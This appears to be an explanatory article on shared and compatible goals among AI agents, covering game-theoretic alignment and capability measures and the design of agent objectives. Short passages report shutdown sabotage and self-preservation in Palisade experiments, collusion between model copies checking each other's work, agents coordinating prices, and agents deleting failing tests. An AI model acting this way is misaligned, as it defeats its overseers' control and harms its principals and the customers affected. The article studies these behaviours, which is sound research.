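# Shared goals in networks of AI agents: compatible objectives, coordination and divergence

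## What it means for AI agents to share a goal

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that each choose their own actions and affect one another's results. Older examples include warehouse robots and trading algorithms. Many of today's agents are language models with tools and a task, and they often work in groups where one agent splits up a job, assigns the parts to others and collects the results. Whether the agents in such a group cooperate depends a good deal on what they are trying to achieve. People often use the phrase "sharing a goal" for several different situations, including some in which the agents are rivals.

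### Basic terms

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a program that looks for a flight under $300 and tries the next airport if it finds none. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case the traveller. A *network* is a set of agents that pass messages, data or tasks to one another, such as the flight-finder, a hotel-booker and a third agent that checks both bookings against the traveller's calendar. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, distinguishes two settings. A single principal may deploy several agents on one job, or agents working for different principals may interact, as when the hotel has its own agent setting the room rate.

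A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a courier agent assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives today, 6 to one that arrives tomorrow and 0 to one that never arrives. These numbers determine both how the agent ranks the outcomes and how it treats risk. It is indifferent between a sure delivery tomorrow and a gamble with a 60% chance of delivery today and a 40% chance of losing the parcel, because 0.6 × 10 = 6.

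Doubling every number and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5. The gamble is then worth 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17, again the same as a sure delivery tomorrow. In general, for agents that weigh outcomes by their probabilities, two utility functions U and V express the same preferences exactly when V = aU + b for some positive number a and any number b. Squaring the original numbers gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the ranking but changes the preferences, because the agent would now take the gamble at any chance above 36%. So two agents can have the same goal even if their numbers never match, and a score of 25 for one agent against 10 for another is no evidence that the first cares more.

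A *game* is any situation in which what each agent gets depends on what the others choose. For example, two agents might each save half of a data set in format A or B, with the result usable only if the formats match. A *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, is a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. In this example, it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose A, and also for both to choose B.

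### Paperclips in the world, and paperclips of one's own

In the strictest sense, agents share a goal when they have the same utility function over states of the world. The stock example in AI safety is an agent that values only the number of paperclips in the world. Suppose there are two such agents, A and B. A has a roll of wire that it could bend into 1,000 clips, but B has a better machine and could make 1,200 from the same roll. A gives B the wire because their goal doesn't depend on who makes the clips.

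Now change the goal slightly, so that each agent wants to have made the most paperclips. The wording is still the same for both agents, but it is a *self-referring goal*, one that mentions its holder, and the two agents now want different things. There is a milder version too, in which each agent simply wants to make as many clips as it can and pays no attention to the other's count. The effect on A of giving up the wire, compared with using it, is quite different in the three cases:

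| What each agent values | Change in A's score if it hands over the wire |
| --- | --- |
| Paperclips in the world | +200 |
| Paperclips it has made itself | −1,000 |
| Its lead over the other agent | −2,200 |

Hammond and colleagues make the same distinction with a different example. Two agents have *symmetric* objectives if each wants a prize that only one can win, and *identical* objectives if they are on a team that wins or loses the prize together.

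The distinction is older than AI agents. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces this usage and a related test from Thomas Nagel. Nagel's test is whether the general form of a reason contains an essential reference to the person who has it. One can apply it to two AI agents by replacing every "I" and "my" in each agent's goal with that agent's name and checking whether the resulting sentences match. They match if both agents have the goal "The world contains many paperclips". If both have the goal "I have made the most paperclips", the sentences become "A has made the most paperclips" and "B has made the most paperclips", which don't match.

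It is hard to know how many real agents have self-referring goals. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article about which AI to hold responsible for a harm, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call such goals "indexical" and suspect that many agents have them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Likewise, a system trained to be helpful might want to be the one that helps, rather than just want the user to get help.

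Sometimes the designers themselves make an objective refer to the agent pursuing it. In the test described on Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its own money balance at the end. That is harmless while the agent is alone. But the test's maker, Andon Labs, also has an "Arena" mode in which several agents each run a machine at the same location, which Futurism quotes the company as saying leads to "price wars and tough strategy decisions". The agents' objectives are worded identically, but a sale by one agent may take business from another.

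### One task with different values, one outcome for different goals

"Sharing a goal" often means only that two agents have the same assigned task. They may still pursue different goals, because the instruction is only one of the things that shape what an agent pursues. Arbel and colleagues list the others: the training data, the examples and rewards used in two later stages of training, the provider's standing instructions, and the environment. For example, two agents from different companies could both have the task of making a program pass its tests, but training could leave one aiming only for passing tests and the other also giving weight to whether the program works. They would usually write the same fix, but would act differently when the quickest way to pass is to delete the failing test.

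Some evidence suggests that the same instruction can affect different models differently. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research on whether models interfere with being shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers reworded the instruction to refer to shutting down the machine instead of the model itself, o3 resisted less, but the other models they tested showed no such effect. Behaviour in a contrived test is a rough guide to values, but this result counts against assuming that the same words produce the same objective in every model.

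In the loosest sense, AI agents share a goal when their objectives are *compatible*, meaning that a single outcome can satisfy both to a high degree, even if they have no objective in common. Suppose one agent wants a cheap conference venue and another wants a venue without stairs. A cheap hall on the ground floor satisfies both, and neither agent needs to care about the other's aim or even know of it. Compatibility comes in degrees and depends on the available options. If the hall closes and the remaining cheap venues all have stairs, the two agents are at odds, although neither objective has changed.

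### Two copies of one model

Two copies of one model with the same prompt are the surest case of a shared goal, provided the goal is about the world. If the prompt is to fill the world with paperclips, and the model adopts that goal as written, both copies rank outcomes the same way. They may still interfere with each other, since each sees different messages and forms different beliefs, but they don't disagree about ends.

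Two copies of the same model, each given the prompt "finish with more money than any other agent", become opponents unless each takes "I" to cover both copies. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent, because Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on. Software copies could be like either pair. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, argues that the boundary of an AI's self can coherently be drawn in many places, including around the running instance, the model or the persona.

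In an October 2026 experiment, Hao and Ho tested whether language models regard an identical deployment as themselves (*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*). For each of five open-weight models, they trained separate versions to identify "I" with the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The training set for each version was 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and expressed no wishes or intentions. When told that an identical deployment was running elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was the model itself, the original models said yes less than 1% of the time. The share was 70% for models trained to identify with their weights, 80% with their goal, 83% with their preferences and 0% with the running instance. The goal-trained versions also approved a plan to shut them down and give their work to the identical deployment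 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models.

Models seem to read "I win" as "this copy wins" by default, and a modest amount of training can change that. But Hao and Ho tested choices in written scenarios and did not set two copies against each other with something at stake. In the Palisade experiments, however, models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt described the machine as hosting their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a hint that some models extend their self-concern to copies. That's possible, but the models also learned from the added sentence that they would never run again, which makes any shutdown sound worse.

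Copies of a model share the values they bring to an assigned task, including any quirks left by training. If one copy is inclined to delete a failing test, the other probably is too. This makes them agree with each other, but not necessarily with their principal. Their agreement also may not last, because the task each copy acts on can drift as its own message history grows.

Whether agents' goals are compatible depends on their environment, even when the agents are copies with the same prompt. Two copies told to "book your user a table at seven" for different users at the same restaurant will both succeed if two tables are free, but will compete if only one is. Hammond and colleagues mention a worse possibility, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

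### What a team needs beyond a common aim

Agents may want the same outcome and still not be a team. Computer scientists studied this difference around 1990, using a convoy as their standard example. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they are not working as a team. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) asked what changes when two drivers, A and B, agree that A will lead until B knows the way home.

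Suppose first that each driver only intends to do his part, and each knows that the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, his goal has become impossible, so he drops it and drives off. If B recognises the road, his goal is complete, so he pulls over. Worse, the arrangement can fail even when neither happens. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would have stopped, B may be afraid to pull over because A might misread the stop.

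Their remedy is a stronger kind of commitment, which they call a *joint persistent goal*. It rests on *mutual belief*: each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Let p be the goal and q the reason for having it. Two agents are jointly committed to p when

- they mutually believe that p is not yet true, and that both want it to become true;
- until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, they also mutually believe that each of them either still wants p, or has privately found that p is achieved or hopeless and wants the other to know it.

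Under the last clause, an agent that discovers the goal has been achieved or is impossible may stop pursuing it, but must then commit to telling its partner. In the convoy, B has to signal before he turns off. Peter Stone's course slides on the theory extend this duty to a member that finds the goal has become irrelevant. According to Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991), agents accept some overhead and in return can share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. For language-model agents, the overhead is a few messages. If five agents are searching for one document and the agent that finds it stops without telling the others, the other four go on searching.

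This kind of commitment doesn't correspond to any one of the senses of a shared goal above. Because p is a single proposition about the world, two agents that each want to win can't be jointly committed to "I win". Two agents with different utility functions can still be jointly committed to finishing a bridge, each for its own reasons. Agents with identical utility functions are not automatically a team in this sense, since they may not know that they have the same goal.

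According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that teamwork needs no special definition, because ordinary intentions and mutual beliefs are enough if they interlock in the right way. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, complained that the formulas were too far from any real implementation. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief in the end, but if messages are sometimes lost, the sender of the last confirmation never knows whether it arrived. The rule about telling the others still seems sound, and a designer can adopt it without the infinite regress of mutual belief.

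### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of agent groups by how the agents' objectives relate and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same objective, or nearly so. The objective must be identical, not just symmetric, which is rare among people. Two players on a team both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point. A principal can much more easily give several AI agents exactly the same goal, but they can still fail. In one experiment, a model trained to pull right for emergency vehicles, following US rules, was paired with one trained to pull left, following Indian conventions. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the clash was deliberately built into the training, the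 experiment shows that such failures can happen but provides little evidence of how common they are.

*Conflict* has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. It is any outcome, among agents whose objectives differ but overlap, that could be improved for at least one agent without making any other worse off. (Economists say such an outcome is not on the Pareto frontier.) Wars and overfished lakes are both examples. If two paperclip agents care only about their lead over each other, they are in a pure contest, which is not conflict in this sense because every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Two agents that each care only about how many clips they make themselves can be in conflict, for instance if each holds wire that suits the other's machine and they fail to trade.

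*Collusion is* cooperation that people do not want, typically secret and harmful to someone else. Price-fixing is the classic case, but agents with closely matching goals can also collude when one copy of a model checks another's work and approves something both copies prefer to what their principal wants. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, so the agents' cooperation failed and the simulated customers got a lower price.

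## Measuring how compatible objectives are

Compatibility comes in degrees, and a numerical measure of it would let a designer compare two pairs of agents, or work out whether a bad result came from clashing objectives or from poor play. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) makes a detailed proposal. In a *delegation game*, each player is an agent acting for its own principal. The agents make all the choices, and every outcome has separate scores for the agents and the principals.

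### Two cars and two routes

The running example has two self-driving cars, each with one passenger. Route A is a motorway and route B follows the beachfront. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2, but if both cars take the same route, congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers have their own route preferences.

| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' scores | Cars' average | Passengers' scores | Passengers' average |
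| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Car 1 does better on A either way, and so does car 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to take A. This gives the cars an average of 3, and Sourbut and colleagues call this average *welfare*. The highest average the cars can reach is 4, by splitting up. The *ideal* is 6, the average if both cars could have their favourite outcome at the same time, which is impossible because each wants A to itself.

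In equilibrium, the cars are therefore 3 points short of the ideal. They lose one of those points by failing to cooperate, since they could toss a coin for route A and expect 4 each. They can't gain the other two however well they cooperate, because their objectives aren't compatible enough.

### Rescaling the utilities

Since different numbers can express the same preferences, Sourbut and colleagues start by rescaling each utility function u. They subtract a shift c and divide by the size m of what is left:

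v = (u − c) / m

Several choices of c and m work. In their experiments, c is the mean score over all outcomes and m is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, subtracting c from its scores gives 0 for every outcome, so its v is 0 everywhere.

Car 1's scores, in the order of the table, are 3, 6, 2 and 0, with a mean of 2.75. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. The squares of these add up to 18.75, so m is 4.33. Dividing by m gives 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64. Car 2 has the same numbers with the middle two swapped. Two agents get the same list exactly when they have the same preferences.

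The calculation includes the outcome in which both cars take B, although sensible agents would avoid it. Sourbut and colleagues include it deliberately because they want to measure preferences alone, and which outcomes actually occur depends partly on how capable the agents are.

### How well a car matches its passenger

*Individual alignment* compares an agent with its principal. Take the two rescaled lists, subtract one from the other, find the size of the difference, halve it and subtract the result from 1:

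IA = 1 − ½ × size(v of principal − v of agent)

Each list has size 1, so the difference is at most 2, which it reaches only when the preferences are exact opposites. IA therefore runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

Passenger 1's scores rescale to −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 0. The difference from car 1's list has size 1.53, which gives an IA of 0.24. For car 2 and passenger 2, the difference has size 0.20 and the IA is 0.90. These values fit the table, where passenger 1 most wants the beachfront without the other car, which car 1 ranks third of four, while car 2 and passenger 2 agree on both the best and worst outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues use a different shift and norm, which simplify the arithmetic, and get 0.33 and 0.83 for the same pairs. The order is the same, but values are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

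### How well the cars match each other

*Collective alignment*, or CA, compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the welfare of the group. The imaginary agent's list, μ, is the sum of all the agents' shifted utilities divided by the sum of their sizes:

μ = Σ(uᵢ − cᵢ) / Σmᵢ

CA is 1 minus the average distance between μ and the agents' own lists, with more weight on agents whose utilities have a larger size:

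CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) × size(μ − vᵢ)

For the cars, μ is 0.06, 0.29, 0.29 and −0.64. Car 1's list differs from μ only where the cars split up, by 0.46 in one direction and 0.46 in the other, so its distance from μ is 0.65. Car 2's list is equally far from μ, so CA = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

With this shift and norm, the CA of two agents whose utilities have the same size is 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their scores. It is 0 in a pure contest, 1 for identical preferences and about 0.29 for uncorrelated scores. The cars' scores have a correlation of 0.15, which gives the CA of 0.35, so by this measure the cars are barely more aligned than two agents whose scores are unrelated.

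An older idea from game theory shows where the cars disagree. As *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explains, Kalai and Kalai found that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a team game, where both players always get the same score, and a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The cars' team game has scores of 3, 4, 4 and 0. The zero-sum game adds 0, 2, −2 and 0 to car 1's scores and subtracts the same amounts from car 2's. So the cars agree about congestion and disagree only about who gets the motorway. The zero-sum game has size 2.83, which is 0.65 of the size of each car's shifted utilities, the same 0.65 as before.

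Unlike individual alignment, collective alignment (CA) depends on the scale of each agent's scores. If all of car 2's scores are multiplied by 10, its preferences don't change, but the imaginary agent now wants mostly what car 2 wants, and CA rises from 0.35 to 0.78. Sourbut and colleagues intend stronger preferences to count for more. The problem is that raw utilities aren't comparable between agents, so someone has to supply a common scale, such as money or minutes of delay. Only a CA of exactly 1 is unaffected by scale, because it occurs when all the agents have the same preferences.

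### Compatible without being identical

The passengers have a CA of about 0.63, well below 1. Yet both get their highest possible score if car 1 takes B and car 2 takes A, so their best reachable welfare equals their ideal welfare of 5. Passenger 1 prefers both cars on B to both on A, and passenger 2 prefers the reverse, but this disagreement doesn't lower their scores because neither has to settle for those outcomes.

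Identical preferences guarantee that the best reachable welfare equals the ideal, then, but the two can also be equal without identical preferences. For cases in between, Sourbut and colleagues prove a bound for n agents:

ideal − best reachable ≤ K × (Σmᵢ / n) × (1 − CA)

K is a constant that depends on the norm, and for the Euclidean norm it can be 1. The imaginary agent can't rate any real agent's favourite outcome above the outcome that is best for the group. A real agent may rate its own favourite higher than the imaginary agent does, but only by as much as their lists differ. Averaging over the real agents gives the bound.

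For the cars, the bound is 4.33 × 0.65 = 2.83, and the true gap is 2. For the passengers, the bound is 1.06, and the true gap is 0. When the sizes of the utilities are fixed, high collective alignment therefore rules out a large gap, while low collective alignment allows one without guaranteeing it. A designer who needs agents to be compatible, but not necessarily identical, would do better to measure the gap directly when there are few enough outcomes to list.

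### Why capability is a separate measure

Agents' actions are an unreliable measure of whether their objectives are compatible. In 2021 a user of the forum LessWrong asked, in *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, how to place games on a scale between pure contests and games with a common payoff. The answer the user accepted scores a player's choice by how good it is for the other player, compared with the best and worst the player could have done. Each car scores 0 on this measure in equilibrium, since taking A is the worst it can do to the other. But a player can get full marks even in a pure contest, where the objectives are opposed, by choosing what is best for its opponent.

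Another contributor gave a reason not to base the measure on behaviour. Suppose an AI steals from a person who can't steal back without being killed. If the person were as powerful as the AI, the situation would become a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would be better off if neither did. Some kinds of reasoner would cooperate in that game. If the AI is one of them, a measure based on behaviour would show it becoming aligned, although only the person's power had changed.

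Sourbut and colleagues treat alignment as a property of the scores and capability as a property of how the agents play. They prove that any one of their four measures can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other three stay fixed.

*Individual capability* is how far an agent gets from its worst available score to its best, given what the others do. If car 2 is on A, car 1 can get 2 or 3. If car 1 picks the better route nine times in ten, it averages 2.9, so its capability is 0.9.

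*Collective capability*, CC, is how much the agents gain by working together. The starting point is the welfare of the worst equilibrium, w₀, or a lower figure, w_low, if the agents are individually too weak to play an equilibrium properly. Agents with collective capability CC reach a welfare of at least

w_low + CC × (best reachable − w₀)

For two perfectly rational cars, w_low and w₀ are both 3 and the best is 4. If the cars average 3.5, their CC is 0.5. If they toss a coin for the motorway, they average 4 and their CC is 1. CC does not depend on how they reach that average, whether through messages, binding promises or a traffic rule.

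Small errors by individual agents can make the collective outcome much worse. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which perfectly rational agents reach the ideal outcome, but agents that are even slightly irrational may end up close to the worst one.

### How much the principals lose

What matters in the end is how the passengers fare. Their *welfare regret* is the best average they could have had minus the average they get. In the cars' equilibrium it is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The main theorem says that this regret is never more than the sum of three terms:

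- **Mismatch between agents and principals:** (4K / n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ), where m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's shifted utilities.
- **Poor play by the agents:** r × [(w₀ − w_low) + (1 − CC)(best reachable − w₀)], where r converts the agents' scores into the principals'.
- **A remainder,** which can be positive when the agents' scores weigh the principals differently from the principals' own scores. It vanishes if the ratio m̂ᵢ/mᵢ is the same for every pair, or if the agents have identical preferences.

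The remainder is needed because perfect alignment and perfect cooperation still don't guarantee the highest average. Suppose one plan saves passenger 1 two minutes and another saves passenger 2 five minutes. Each car ranks the plans as its passenger does, but car 1 counts ten points per minute saved and car 2 counts only one. The cars choose the first plan because its combined score is 20 points rather than 5, although it saves less time. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that such agents reach an outcome on the Pareto frontier, where no principal could gain without another losing.

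For the two cars in equilibrium, the mismatch term is 3.0 and the other two terms add up to 1.3, so the guarantee limits the passengers' loss to 4.3. This adds no information, because they could never lose more than 3.5, the difference between their best and worst averages. The guarantee is informative only when all three terms are fairly small.

A more telling example in the same paper gives the cars individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a CC of 0.5. When the cars average 3.5, their passengers average anywhere from 2.75 to 4.56, depending on how often each car takes each route. A car's objective doesn't depend on whether its passenger prefers the beach, so two cars can cooperate equally well in ways that are much better or worse for their passengers. Changing the cars' objectives would be one remedy.

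Sourbut and colleagues also tested the theory on random games. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment limited welfare even when the other measures were high. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. The scores in these games were drawn at random and lacked the structure that congestion gives to the routes, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for how real agents will perform.

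### High alignment with nearly everything lost

Collective alignment can be close to 1 even when the outcome is very bad. The proof uses the *Traveller's Dilemma*. In a common version, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for the same lost suitcase. The airline pays both the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds $2 for the traveller who claimed less and deducts $2 from the other. If both claim $100, both get $100. But either could claim $99 and get $101, and the other would then do better with $98. The same incentive to undercut exists at every amount above $2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

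The travellers' payments never differ by more than $4, and their CA is about 0.92, yet they get $2 each when they could have had $100. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, CA approaches 1 and the share of welfare lost approaches 100%, even though each agent is perfectly rational and perfectly aligned with its principal. This happens because CA averages disagreement over all outcomes, while an equilibrium depends on comparisons between neighbouring outcomes, where a $2 bonus can outweigh a $1 drop in the claim.

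The theorem allows for this, because agents stuck in the only equilibrium have a CC of 0. Two travellers who could sign a binding agreement would have no trouble. High collective alignment means that there is little to fight over, and the agents may still need some means of making and keeping a deal. (Even agents with identical goals can fail, if there are several equilibria and they don't settle on the same one.)

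Capability is also the hardest of the measures to estimate. An observer who has a sample of outcomes with every agent's scores can calculate alignment on that sample. But to judge capability, the observer has to know what else the agents could have achieved, and agents of fixed ability may never show it. Watching the agents only as a group also doesn't reveal how each would do alone.

Sourbut and colleagues get round this by assuming that no score is negative and that the observer sees the agents both alone and together. Even then they get only an upper limit, which for collective capability is the worst welfare observed divided by the best. Two rational cars with a collective capability of 0.5, whose average score varies between 3.5 and 4, would have an upper limit of 0.88, which makes them look much better at cooperating than they are. In tests on 100 random games, the estimates of alignment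 were far more accurate than those of capability.

Even the alignment estimates start from known scores. Nobody can read a utility function directly from a language model, and some models may not have preferences consistent enough for one to exist. For language models, the formulas are therefore more useful for reasoning about what could go wrong than for measuring an actual system.

### Misalignment in a mixed population

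Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, take a different approach that doesn't need a score for every outcome. They start with a population of people and AI agents and divide life into *problem areas*, such as buying food. Each agent has at most one goal per area and a weight w from 0 to 1 for how much the area matters to it. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c, from 0 for fully compatible to 1 for mutually exclusive. Misalignment in an area is then the average, over all pairs of agents, of

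c × √(w₁ × w₂)

If all weights are 1, this is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals.

The main example has a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For food, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the shop wants profit, and the recommender is designed to maximize the checkout total. These goals are mostly compatible, so every conflict value is 0.1 and misalignment is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, so the conflict value between the customer and the recommender is 0.9, and misalignment rises to 0.42. The average misalignment across both areas is 0.26.

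The two separate figures are more useful than the average because they show that the same three parties can nearly agree on one matter and be at odds on another. A single score like CA hides this. Averaging is more misleading in a second example, which involves pedestrians and self-driving cars and uses eight areas taken from a driving simulator's list of penalties. With equal numbers of pedestrians and cars and complete conflict in every area, the formula gives about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians but only 0.11 overall, because most of the other areas have low weights. Someone who saw only the overall figure might think there was little to worry about.

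The square root causes a more serious problem for AI safety. If one agent gives an area a weight of 0, the pair's misalignment there is 0, however much the other agent cares about it. Kierans and colleagues treat such an agent as having no goal in that area, and so nothing to conflict with. But a car that gives pedestrian collisions a weight of 0 is a danger to pedestrians, and the formula would still give a misalignment of 0 in that area.

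The maximum misalignment score also depends on the number of goals. In a large population with k mutually exclusive goals, the score peaks at about (k − 1)/k, when equal numbers hold each goal. Two hostile camps of equal size therefore score about 0.5, while five score about 0.8. The score is a reasonable measure of the chance that two randomly chosen members of the population have conflicting goals, but it doesn't measure how severe the conflict would be.

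An earlier version with appendices, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), acknowledges that the model also captures goals at only one moment, ignores differences in power, and cannot represent goals that help each other. The last limitation matters for the two cars. If each car's goal is "have the motorway to myself", the conflict value is 1, and at full weight so is the misalignment, as if the cars were enemies. The model counts their shared interest in avoiding congestion only if the analyst adds it as a separate area with a conflict value of 0, which lowers the average to 0.5. Kierans and colleagues chose the conflict values in the shopping example themselves, so the 0.42 summarises their judgement rather than measuring a real shop.

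## Giving each agent a local objective that serves the common one

The two cars had fixed objectives, but a designer who builds every agent in a network can choose what each one pursues. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) call the score for the whole network's result the *world utility*, and the score each agent tries to raise its *private utility*. The designer wants to choose private utilities so that the world utility ends up high when every agent tries to raise its own score. The agents are learning programs that try actions, observe their scores and come to favour the actions that scored well. They might run the routers in a data network or a fleet of planetary rovers, with little or no central control.

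### Private scores that move with the total

One idea is to split the world utility into parts and give each agent its part. Wolpert and Tumer use rush-hour traffic to show why this can fail. In their example, each driver's utility is how quickly they arrive, and the world utility is the sum over all drivers. Anything that helped every driver would raise the sum. But each driver chooses alone, and the quickest road for one may slow down everyone else on it, which is why two cars can end up on the same road when they should split up.

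A better condition is that when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the agent's private utility rises exactly when the world utility rises. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a system that meets this condition *factored*. The cars' own scores don't meet it. If both cars are on the motorway and car 1 switches to the beachfront, its score falls from 3 to 2, although the total rises from 6 to 8.

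In a factored system, the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium. No agent can raise the world utility from there by moving alone, so no agent can raise its private utility either. But there may be other, worse equilibria. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that several agents moving at once may be able to improve a state that no single agent can.

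For example, the cars' passengers' scores total 5 if both cars take the motorway, 3 if both take the beachfront, 6 if only car 1 takes the motorway and 10 if only car 2 does. Suppose each car's private utility is this total and car 1 is on the motorway alone. The total would fall to 3 if only car 1 switched and to 5 if only car 2 switched, so both stay where they are. They would have to swap routes together to reach 10.

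### Why a shared score gets harder to learn from

The simplest factored system is a *team game*, in which every agent's private utility is the world utility. In a large team, though, an agent can hardly tell how its own action affected that utility.

Suppose each of n agents chooses an action that either adds 1 to the world utility or subtracts 1. An agent that switches its action changes the world utility by 2. While the other agents are still choosing at random, their total contribution varies with a standard deviation of √(n − 1), which is 1 in a team of two and 10 in a team of 101. An agent in the larger team therefore needs about 100 times as many trials to estimate the effect of its own action with the same precision.

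Wolpert and Tumer's second requirement, *learnability*, measures this. It is the typical change in an agent's score when only its own action varies, divided by the typical change when only the other agents' actions vary. In the example, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Learnability would be infinite if an agent's score depended only on its own action, but that is rarely possible in a factored system because the value of one agent's action usually depends on what the others do.

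A team game also requires a lot of communication. In a large data network, every router would have to receive the throughput of the entire network at every step.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot affect

Both requirements can be largely met with a *difference utility*. Write a for the agent's own action, o for everyone else's actions and G for the world utility. The agent's private utility is then

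U(a, o) = G(a, o) − D(o)

where D can be any quantity that doesn't depend on a. If the agent switches from a to a′, D stays the same and U changes by G(a′, o) − G(a, o), which is exactly the change in the world utility. So every difference utility is factored, and the designer is free to choose a D that removes as much of the noise as possible.

One choice for D is the world utility with the agent's action deleted or replaced by a fixed default. Wolpert and Tumer call the resulting utility the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In the example with n agents, the others' contributions appear in both G and D and cancel, leaving only the agent's own +1 or −1, however large the team.

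If an agent's action influences what others do later, the designer has to delete those later effects too, because otherwise D would still depend on the action. The deletion is only a formal step in the calculation, so the designer doesn't have to work out what would actually have happened without the agent.

Another choice for D is the average of G over all the actions the agent might have taken, given what the others did. This gives the *aristocrat utility*. Under mild approximations, it has the highest learnability of any difference utility, but it takes more computation.

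In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared the wonderful life utility with a team game on a packing problem. Twenty agents each chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the agents with the wonderful life utility used 3.32 bins on average, while those in the team game used 7.84. Both systems are factored and the agents used the same learning method, so the gap comes from learnability.

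The wonderful life utility doesn't always remove enough noise, though. Tumer and Wolpert also tested teams of 100 to 1,000 agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Having more devices makes a better set possible, and even random choice improved as their number grew. Only the agents with the aristocrat utility improved faster than random choice did.

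### The two cars with new objectives

Let the world utility be the sum of the two cars' scores. Without car 1, car 2 would get 6 on the motorway (A) or 2 on the beachfront (B). Subtracting these amounts from the total gives car 1's wonderful life utility:

| Car 1, car 2 | Total | Total without car 1 | Car 1's new score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| A, B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
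| B, B | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Car 1 now does better on B if car 2 is on A (2 against 0), and better on A if car 2 is on B (6 against −2). The same is true for car 2, so both cars taking A is no longer an equilibrium. The equilibria are the two splits, each worth the maximum of 8, although the cars still have to settle on one.

Each car's new score equals its old score minus the harm it does to the other car. When both cars are on A, car 1 gets 3 but lowers car 2's score by 3, so its new score is 0. A road authority could create the same incentive with a toll. Economists have a similar rule, the Groves mechanism, which Wolpert and colleagues describe as giving each participant its marginal contribution to the total.

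With only two agents, learnability improves only slightly. If car 2 picks its route at random, car 1 scores on average 3 points more on A than on B under the plain total, the wonderful life utility and the aristocrat utility. The variance around those averages is 8.5 for the total, 6.5 for the wonderful life utility and 6.25 for the aristocrat utility.

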